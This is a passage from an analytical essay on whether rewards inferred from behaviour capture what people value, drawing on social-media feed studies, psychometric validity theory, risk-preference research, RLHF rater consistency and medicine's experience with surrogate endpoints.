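Healy discusses the general version of this question under Smith's term "parallelism", the assumption that what happens in the laboratory also happens outside it. Healy thinks experiments can't guarantee this, but that their results are at least worth considering in the field. Researchers studying inferred values could make their results more likely to carry over by designing experiments that more closely resemble the cases that worry them.

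Researchers could start with habit. They could pay people to press a left-hand key every day for several weeks, until pressing it became automatic, and then announce that only the right-hand key would now earn money. Anyone who kept pressing the left key would be doing something they had almost no reason to value. If a method could attribute those presses to habit without being told that the payment had changed, it would have done what Mara's case requires, in a setting where the true reward is known. Other experiments could use rewards that arrive late, conflict with each other or become clear only with experience. The people running the method shouldn't know the true reward until they have committed to an answer.

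The Zurich experiment gives a first hint about whether corrections learned from assigned rewards also improve measurements of things people already care about. Among all participants, sellers valued the chocolates at 3.84 francs more than buyers did. Among the 81 who had shown that they understood the procedure, the difference was 3.02 francs. Screening out confusion therefore reduced the gap by about a fifth, though part of that reduction could be chance. The card test can't show whether the remaining 3 francs reflect another mistake or a real difference in how people value what they own. Researchers would need evidence about the chocolates themselves to find out.

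## How far does social media engagement depart from what users value?

Social media companies constantly infer from behavior what people want to see of their friends and their politics, both of which matter to people. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that social media had 5.24 billion users in late 2025 and that a typical user spent more than two hours a day across platforms.

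Social media platforms use ranking algorithms to order the posts in each user's feed. Most of these algorithms predict engagement, meaning measured use of the platform, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. One was whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Ranking posts by predicted engagement treats engagement as if it were the reward, although the algorithm doesn't infer a reward function the way IRL does. Researchers can ask users what they think of the same posts, which lets them test on a large scale whether engagement reflects what users value.

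A platform could misread Mara's engagement in several ways that are easy to confuse. She may keep watching videos when she would rather stop, because her impulses conflict with her judgment. She may use an app only because her friends do, and wish that none of them had it. Her choice is then sensible, but she is in a collective trap. Or she may want, even on reflection, posts that make her despise people who vote differently. A feed full of such posts would serve her values at other people's expense.

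### Watching more and getting less out of it

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, who share control. Each video has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self. If it does, the user automatically watches another. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after the British word for food that makes you want another bite.

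The reflective self gets an average value of v from each video until it has had enough. After each one, it still wants more with probability q. Watching a video also uses up time that would be worth W elsewhere. Once the reflective self has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until a video fails to hook the impulsive self. On average, if the user opens the app at all:

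videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

gain to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In the first formula, 1/(1 − q) is the number of videos the reflective self wants, and p/(1 − p) is the number the impulsive self adds.

Suppose each video Mara wants is worth 2 to her and takes time worth 1, and q is 0.8, so that she wants five videos on average. The platform then tries some changes:

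| Feed | p | q | Videos watched | Gain to her reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |

Mara watches nine videos on each of the last two feeds, but one feed is worth nine times as much to her as the other. A platform that only counts videos can't tell them apart. If it makes the videos more tempting, its count keeps rising until p reaches 5/6, when she watches ten videos and gains nothing. Beyond that point a visit would leave her worse off, so her reflective self stops opening the app and her viewing drops to zero. This might explain why some people delete their accounts when they have been using them most.

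The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, but it sees only how long they stay. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a party host who keeps refilling whatever bowl the guests empty, which works well for salad but badly for potato chips. Tempting content can still be good for users. If more tempting videos were also somewhat better, so that v was 2 + 0.8p, Mara's gain would rise from 5 to 6 as p went from 0 to 0.5, then fall to zero at a p of about 0.9, while her viewing rose throughout.

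Kleinberg and colleagues make the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones. They also assume that the reflective self decides whether to open the app and accurately predicts how the visit will go. Under these assumptions, regular visits would show that the app is worth opening, even if each visit lasts too long. If Mara opens it without thinking, she doesn't fit the model, and her visits are weaker evidence that the app is worth opening.

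### Asking people about their own tweets

Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

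Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random tweet from the algorithm would beat a random recent one about 52% of the time, or about 45% of the time among political tweets. Both differences are small, but Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so one might have expected them to like its choices much more.

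Anger accounts for much of the difference between the feeds. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and readers felt angrier after reading them. The algorithm also selected more tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and its selections made readers feel worse about that side. However, readers also reported feeling slightly happier.

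This comparison can't show how far engagement departs from value for any single tweet, because Milli and colleagues compared two feeds and didn't match each rating to what the person did with that tweet. Some of the algorithm's poor choices may have come from bad predictions of engagement. The chronological feed is also a weak baseline, since both feeds could fall well short of what people would pick for themselves.

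*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) examines the conflict between impulse and reflection more directly. Its experiment compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the "actual" recommendations and enjoyed them more. But they felt better off after the "ideal" ones, thought their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

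People enjoyed the choices of the algorithm that followed their actual wants, so it did well if an inferred reward has to match how people feel in the moment. The algorithm that made the ideal recommendations did better if the reward has to match their considered judgment. People were also more willing to come back for the ideal recommendations, which suggests that some behavior carries more information about their judgment than clicks do. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict this, because in it the reflective self decides whether to return.

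### Comparing feeds with people's general values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values in life rather than about individual posts. They used a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition and achievement. A language model trained on human judgments then labeled the values each post expressed. Among posts from accounts people followed, the researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to appear in "For You", the feed that X's algorithm ranks.

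The study compared people's values with those in the posts using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and a correlation of −0.150 with the values the algorithm favored. The algorithm promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

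Epstein and colleagues also recorded what people did for 24 hours after the researchers collected their feeds. The values in the posts that people liked and reposted resembled their own, but those in the posts they replied to mostly didn't:

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm favored | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
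| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm may learn to show them more such posts, which may draw more replies. Epstein and colleagues say this still needs a causal test. The evidence about replies is also limited, because the analysis of people's own engagement used 961 events from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement.

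In the research behind Stanford University's news story *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, likes and reposts tracked people's values fairly well, but replies did not. The story's claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with is therefore too broad. The problem may lie less in inferring values from behavior than in giving so much weight to replies, which are ambiguous.

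People may reply to a post because of their values without wanting to see more like it, as when someone who cares about refugees answers a cruel post about them. Epstein and colleagues measured the values a post expresses, which may differ from the values that reading it would serve. For example, someone who values caring most might still want to read a post about a security threat.

The −0.150 correlation also measures only how the algorithm chose among posts from accounts people followed. Those posts already leaned toward people's values, so the finished feed could still reflect those values overall, just less well than it might have. The result seems to differ by party. In a replication, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.037, and negative for Democrats, at −0.199. The original data come from September and October 2024, and X may rank posts differently now.

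In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers built a system that ranks posts by people's stated values instead. Users say how much weight each of Schwartz's values should get, and the system reorders their own X feed to match. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw the reordered feed next to the original, without labels, and had to say which was which. They could tell the feeds apart, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once.

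Across 188 feeds, ranking posts by users' values produced an order almost unrelated to the engagement ranking. The average correlation, based on how many pairs of posts kept their order, was 0.06. About 53% of pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected from random shuffling. But users can recognize that a feed matches their questionnaire answers without preferring it, so the correlation doesn't show how much better off they would be with the new order.

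### When users would rather nobody had the app

Suppose Mara's reflective self is in full control and she still opens TikTok every evening, because her friends spend lunch talking about what they saw there. Her choice shows that she prefers using the app to being left out, but not whether she is glad the app exists.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both preferences in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They then asked the same question on the assumption that the experimenters had also asked the other participating students at the same university to deactivate, for money. Finally, they asked what each student would pay, or need to receive, for all participating students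 to deactivate together. Current users gave these average answers:

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quitting after the others had been asked to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Judging by the first row, TikTok is worth $55 to its average user. Judging by the last, she would pay $24 to have it removed for everybody, including herself. These figures are consistent because the first compares using TikTok with being the only one without it, while the second compares using it with nobody having it. Together they imply that being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse for her than nobody having it. Other people's use therefore imposes a $79 loss on her, and she recovers $55 of it by joining. The same calculation for Instagram gives a loss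 of $53, of which the average user recovers $47.

Bursztyn and colleagues stress that the trap can catch fully rational people, so it doesn't depend on weakness of will. The students could win or lose real money with either answer, so the gap isn't a case of saying one thing and doing another. A method that infers rewards from individual use would get the $55 right but could never find the $24, because nobody can choose, on their own, a world in which nobody uses TikTok. Even with a perfect model of Mara's planning, a researcher would have to offer her that option to learn what it is worth to her.

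The experiments used a form of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which most people misunderstood when they had to price a $2 card. Bursztyn and colleagues kept only students who passed attention checks and didn't regret their answers, but found similar results with everyone included. When they ran the same experiment on phone map apps, students still put a large positive value on keeping the apps even if everyone would lose them together. Confusion about the procedure or a general dislike of technology therefore probably doesn't explain the reversal for TikTok and Instagram.

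The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to quit may like the apps less than others do. Participants in the Instagram study also thought there was only about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation would happen. This probably made the estimated effect too small, since people who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less.

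The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Judging by their answers about money, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if everyone quit, so trapped users were a minority on Instagram. When the researchers asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. People's answers to the two questions did tend to agree, but the first question suggests that TikTok traps a larger share of its users, while the second suggests that Instagram does. It seems safe to say that many students are trapped, but the number is much less certain.

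### Good for the user, or good for everyone?

Stated preferences may be no better than engagement at serving people other than the user. Milli and colleagues built a new feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than the algorithm's feed. But these differences came almost entirely from dropping tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before.

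So people did want less hostility, but only when it was aimed at them. Milli and colleagues warn that the pool of 20 tweets was small, with half chosen for engagement, and that people might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more. In a variation, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side, but it relied on a value judgment made by the researchers rather than the users.

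A smaller study points the other way. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young adults one minute with a feed of eight posts and recorded what they engaged with. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but didn't engage with such posts more.

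Later, 20 of the participants each built a feed for a fictional user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. They favored trustworthy sources, and their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than random feeds did. Their feeds also had about as much political variety as the engagement-ranked feed. But the researchers had balanced the posts on offer, and choosing for a fictional user encourages people to think about what a feed should contain, so they might fill their own feeds differently.

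The study also can't show how common the gap is. The researchers wanted to interview people who had one, so they screened out those who didn't. This excluded only four of 38 people, but the test was too loose to establish that the gap is nearly universal. Anyone who engaged with an unreliable kind of post and then gave that kind one coin or none counted as having a gap. With ten coins for eight posts, even someone who liked everything equally would give most posts a single coin.

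In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested feeds designed to benefit society. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that gave them either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down toxic posts. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged party stereotypes and the other with posts likely to interest both parties. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

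On average, the alternative rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so X's own ranking wasn't maximizing the time users spent there.

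The researchers found no effect on well-being. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so feeds could affect well-being more than this experiment could detect. Participants did report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, more than any other change, but worsened people's experiences by 0.068. If that result holds up, it is a small but clear example of a feed that was better for society but worse for its readers.

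Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down cut hostility almost as much, by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant harm to people's experiences. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a similar result from an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. A feed ranked by engagement showed users about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the 2024 election, and nearly 80% more after it. A third feed limited the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.

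### How large is the gap?

For posts in general, the gap in ratings is small and favors the algorithm. A platform could reasonably use engagement to judge which of two feeds its users prefer. Political posts, especially angry ones, are the clearest exception, but even there the difference in ratings is modest. The gap between $55 and −$24 for TikTok is much larger, but it concerns whether the app should exist, and reordering the feed wouldn't close it.

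A defender of engagement could argue that even the political gap comes from the surveys. People may enjoy a furious tweet but not want to admit it to a researcher, and after twenty tweets they may answer carelessly. Milli and colleagues dropped people who failed attention checks, but those checks can't detect someone who gives the respectable answer instead of the true one. The results are some evidence against this, because participants who wanted to look good would probably not have asked for as many attacks on the other party as the algorithm was already showing them. They seem to have disliked the anger aimed at them, which is plausible.

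There is less evidence about people like Mara. If she watches cooking videos, nothing here suggests that an engagement algorithm picks worse ones than she would. But Milli and colleagues asked people about tweets one at a time, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the video that keeps Mara up too late can be just as good as the ones before it. She might say yes to every video and still wish she had stopped after five. A researcher would have to ask her about the whole evening to find that out.

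## Can agreement among different measures establish what is valued?

Suppose a researcher asks Mara about her evenings as a whole, and her answers match the reward inferred from her phone. The match seems to be stronger evidence than either measure alone. Psychologists have relied on this kind of agreement for decades because they can't observe something like anxiety directly to check whether a questionnaire measures it accurately.

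### Measuring something nobody can observe

A construct is an attribute that researchers postulate to explain behavior, such as anxiety or intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to test for construct validity when there is no correct answer to compare the measure against. Researchers write down what the construct should and shouldn't be related to, then check those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl called the whole set of predictions a nomological network.

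In an invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might instead measure ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The researchers then find that scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition would probably have been related to career aims, so anxiety is now the better explanation. Correct predictions about very different kinds of behavior are stronger evidence than correct predictions about similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to account for them all.

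A measure can become more trusted than the evidence first used to test it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings agreed roughly with what felt hot, but today nobody would reject a thermometer because a room felt warmer than the reading. Thermometers gained this trust by making other regularities simpler, for example by showing that a substance melts at nearly the same temperature every time. Inferred rewards might likewise start as rough matches to what people say and become more trustworthy than those statements. To get there, an inferred reward for Mara would need similar successes, such as predicting which evenings she regrets, what she would pay to block the app, and what she does on a vacation without her phone.

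This works only if people accept the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. The problem is severe for values. An inferred reward might predict how much Mara enjoys her evenings but not how she judges them afterward. Someone who thinks value is experienced well-being would then accept that the reward captures what she values, while someone who thinks value is a considered ranking would not. More data won't help them agree, because they disagree about which data matter.

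Cronbach and Meehl thought that even with an agreed network, researchers could adopt a construct but not prove it correct. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that researchers rarely carry out the tests Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### When the method matters more than the value

Every score depends partly on what researchers measure and partly on how they measure it. Variation in scores that comes from the method is called method variance. To detect it, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating all the scores. Measures of the same trait should agree (convergent evidence), and they should agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant evidence).

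Suppose a researcher wants to know how much people value health and learning. For each person, the researcher infers a reward from behavior and also runs a survey. The correlations might look like this:

| | Health, inferred | Learning, inferred | Health, survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, inferred | 0.55 | | |
| Health, survey | 0.35 | 0.20 | |
| Learning, survey | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Someone's inferred reward for health predicts their inferred reward for learning (0.55) better than it predicts their own answers about health (0.35). The result would look respectable if the researcher reported only the two figures of 0.35, which show that the inferred rewards for health and learning each agree somewhat with what people say about them. Perhaps people with orderly lives both exercise and read a lot, whatever they care about most, and people who like to look responsible rate everything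 on the survey highly.

The correlations in the table could arise if the variance of each score (how much people's scores differ) had four independent parts: 0.35 from the method, 0.15 from the particular value, 0.20 from something common to all four scores, and 0.30 from noise. Scores for the same value measured by different methods would then correlate at 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, and scores for different values measured by the same method would correlate at 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55.

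The common 0.20 could mean that people who value health also tend to value learning, or that something distorts both methods in the same way. Campbell and Fiske faced the same ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, where a general factor accounted for an estimated 61% of the systematic variance. That factor could have reflected workshop experience or skill at multiple-choice tests.

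Behavioral measures can also correlate because they share a method. In a 1937 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, a researcher measured hunger and thirst in rats with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. Hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 in the wheel, about as strongly as repeated wheel tests of the same drive. Hunger in the wheel and hunger in the box correlated only 0.48. Campbell and Fiske found this pattern in most of the studies they collected.

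Validating a reward with a single method leaves the problem hidden. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) built a reward for household robots from four reasons people might have for putting objects where they do. To check that the reasons were distinct, they had 63 people fill in a questionnaire after arranging virtual rooms. All the ratings came from the same people on the same five-point scale, so the questionnaire alone can't show how much of the result comes from the format. One of the four reasons is "habitual convenience", with the item "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". Habit may be a good reason to keep mugs by the kettle, but a robot that learned it from someone like Mara might put the phone by the bed.

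### When two measures are wrong together

Agreement between two measures is good evidence that they capture what people value only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose two measures of how much people value health each have a variance of 1, with 0.1 from real differences in value, 0.5 from a bias common to both measures, and 0.4 from noise specific to each. If these parts are unrelated, the measures correlate at 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Many psychologists would consider that strong agreement, even though real differences in value account for only a tenth of each measure's variance.

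The correlation would also be 0.6 if value contributed 0.5 and the bias 0.1. It shows only their sum, just as Mara's choices showed only the sum of her preference and her habit. Adding more measures with the same bias barely helps. Averaging two of them halves the noise and raises value's share from 10% to 12.5%. Averaging a thousand would remove nearly all the noise and make the average look almost perfectly reliable, but value's share would still be only about 17%.

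A matrix can expose this bias if it affects every value alike. Suppose the bias is a wish to look responsible, and it raises scores for learning as much as scores for health. If the two values are unrelated, health on one measure will correlate 0.5 with learning on the other. Health correlates 0.6 across the two measures, so the value itself adds only 0.1. Campbell and Fiske called this "relative validity" and thought it might be all researchers could hope for in practice.

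But a matrix can't expose a bias that affects only one value. People who wrongly believe that videos help them sleep will watch more videos and say in surveys that videos are good for them. The belief has no effect on their scores for friendship or learning, so in the matrix it looks exactly like a real preference for videos. False beliefs of this kind seem to me the most serious threat to the approach.

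Correlations also can't reveal an error that is the same for everyone. In one of the explanations for Mara's scrolling, she preferred reading but habit outweighed that preference. If habit added the same amount to everyone's inferred reward for scrolling, inferred rewards would correlate perfectly with people's true preferences, and a perfectly accurate survey would correlate perfectly with both. But a program that relied on the inferred rewards would still fill Mara's evenings with videos. To detect the error, researchers would have to compare the size of the numbers as well as their order, which requires measures on a common scale, such as dollars.

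So the important question about any two measures is what could mislead both at once:

| Evidence about Mara's evenings | Could mislead only one | Could mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that two methods infer from the same phone record | A bad training run | Habit, false beliefs and anything else that shaped the record |
| Phone use and a survey | Habit, or a wish to look good | Her belief that videos help her sleep |
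| A survey and a friend's opinion | A wish to look good to researchers | Whatever Mara tells her friend about herself |
| Phone use and ratings of how she feels until the next morning | Habit, or noisy neighbors | A stressful week, which could cause both the scrolling and the low mood |

Two measures can agree because one influenced the other. In a study of 124 trainee psychologists that Campbell and Fiske discuss, staff and teammates agreed well about who was assertive, with a correlation of 0.71. Teammates' ratings correlated only 0.46 with the trainees' ratings of themselves. But the staff had seen the other ratings before giving their own, so the lower figure is better evidence. Even that figure needs some care, because trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more, at 0.48, with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were.

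### How well do real measures of a preference agree?

Research on risk preference gives the best evidence on whether choices and self-reports reveal the same thing. Economists usually infer risk preference from choices between gambles, while psychologists usually ask people about it. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave people three types of measures, 39 in all: questions about willingness to take risks, questions about how often they do risky things, and behavioral tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The behavioral tasks agreed poorly with the other two types and with each other.

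Frey and colleagues did find a general factor of risk preference. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, a later study that used the same factor, reports that it captured 61% of the variance that the model explained and that people's scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months. Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, said in a press release on the German science news service idw that the factor came from the self-reports and the frequency questions, and that the tasks clearly don't measure risk preference across situations. The tasks could be poor measures. But frequency questions also rely on self-report, so part of the general factor could be a stable way of describing oneself.

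*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 358 measures of risk preference in data from more than 579,000 people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between two questions about willingness to take risks, 0.21 between two questions about how often people take risks, and 0.20 between two behavioral tasks. Between measures of different types, it was about 0.1 or less.

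Noise alone probably doesn't explain the low correlation. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.61 for questions about willingness and only 0.25 for behavioral tasks. Noise of that size would limit the correlation between them to about √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39, even if both measured the same thing. The observed correlation is about a quarter of that. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Topic matters more, since measures agreed better when they concerned the same part of life. Someone who is bold with money can still be careful with their health.

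When two methods give conflicting results, Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. Bagaïni and colleagues find some support for each. Lottery tasks may partly measure skill with numbers. Questions about how often people take risks partly measure opportunity, because people without cars can't drive recklessly. There may also be no general appetite for risk. Whichever explanation is right, a financial adviser who infers a client's risk preference from lottery choices could recommend quite different investments from one who asks the client directly.

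Choices and words can also disagree simply because people can't always explain what they like. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of models for predicting millions of judgments, such as which stories readers voted for and which papers won prizes. One kind was trained directly on the judgments, and the other was limited to criteria that can be put into words. In fields such as creative writing and peer review, the stated criteria captured only 61–85% of what the models trained directly on the judgments could predict. So if Mara's choice of novels doesn't fit her account of what she likes, her account may be incomplete.

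### Answers that don't agree with themselves

A more basic test is reliability, or whether people give the same answer twice. Campbell and Fiske put reliability at one end of a scale, as agreement between the most similar methods possible, and validity at the other, as agreement between the most different ones.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied such tests to the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another saw two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and rated the harm of one at 100 and the other at 0. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's harm ratings for differently worded prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

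These inconsistencies did not cancel out over many raters the way random ones mostly would. Raters with below-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on the remaining ratings would therefore learn a noticeably different idea of harm.

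This shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the new labels are better. Someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity could come from people who use only the top of the scale. Consistency checks also can't detect people who understand the question differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass. Mara's habit would also pass, because it is very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves the resulting reward models.

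Researchers who try to measure AI systems' preferences have run into the same problem sooner. Several groups had built their own methods and checked each only against itself. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put the same 15 outcomes to the same models in five formats. Formats of the same kind agreed closely, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.86. But a forced choice between two outcomes correlated −0.29 and 0.01 with two formats that looked for the threshold at which a model gives up points to avoid an outcome. For the five models with complete data, 87.6% of the differences between models' preferences depended on the format. A researcher who used only the two formats that correlated at 0.99 would have missed this and judged the measurement excellent.

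### Does the value have to exist, and do the consequences count?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that validity depends on causation rather than correlation. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand, and it would still be valid if nobody had ever correlated its readings with anything.

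Under the first half of this definition, if Mara has no settled view about videos and books, no measure of that view can be valid, however well her phone use matches her survey answers. The second half again requires a planner, an account of how her values produce her choices. Researchers can't test that account by changing her love of reading, as they could change the value of a card.

A measure can also meet this definition while mostly measuring bias. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, both measures do, because value causes some of the variation in each. Borsboom and colleagues give a good account of what a measure needs to be about value at all, but someone who wants to act on the measure also needs to know how much of its variation comes from value.

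By contrast, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued in an influential 1989 chapter that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores rather than to the test itself, and that the consequences of using a test are part of the evidence. For example, if a mathematics test keeps good mathematicians out of a course because its questions are hard to read, that counts against the test, since the harm comes from reading difficulty, which the test wasn't supposed to measure. Messick didn't mean that every bad outcome makes a test invalid.

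On this view, which seems right, nobody can say whether Mara's inferred reward is valid without saying what it is for. It might be valid for forecasting how busy the video app will be on Thursday but invalid for planning her evenings.

Consequences are ambiguous too. An advertiser could use an accurate measure of Mara's values to exploit her, and the harm wouldn't make the measure less accurate. If a program planned her evenings and things went well, that wouldn't prove much if she would have been just as happy without it. If she ended up exhausted, the inferred reward may have treated her habit as something she values, the program may have planned badly, or she may think the videos are worth the lost sleep. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with people whose evenings the program didn't plan, using an outcome that everyone had agreed beforehand was the one that mattered.

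## What does medicine's experience with surrogate endpoints show?

Medical researchers routinely run comparisons of this kind. They randomly assign patients to a treatment or a placebo, then count an outcome everyone agrees matters, such as deaths. But waiting for enough deaths to compare can take years, so many trials use a surrogate endpoint, a quick or easy measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, for example, and tumor size for survival. Surrogates make trials smaller, cheaper and shorter, which helps when patients with a deadly disease may die before a longer trial ends.

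An inferred reward plays the same role as a surrogate endpoint. A program that plans Mara's evenings can raise the inferred reward, and its designers hope that doing so will also give her more of what she values. Medical researchers have tested similar hopes many times by checking whether treatments that improved a surrogate also improved outcomes they could count.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

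By the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if their hearts often produced premature beats. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, explains that these beats predicted death even after researchers allowed for how well the heart pumped. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, but nobody had shown that this saved lives. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

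The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to the registry entry reproduced by Veeva, 27 centers began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. All of the patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those in whom the drugs suppressed premature beats, the surrogate endpoint, went on to the main comparison. Of the first 2,309 patients, 1,727 did.

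The researchers then assigned 1,455 of these patients at random to encainide, flecainide or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors who was taking what. The other 272 received either a third drug, moricizine, or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
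|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

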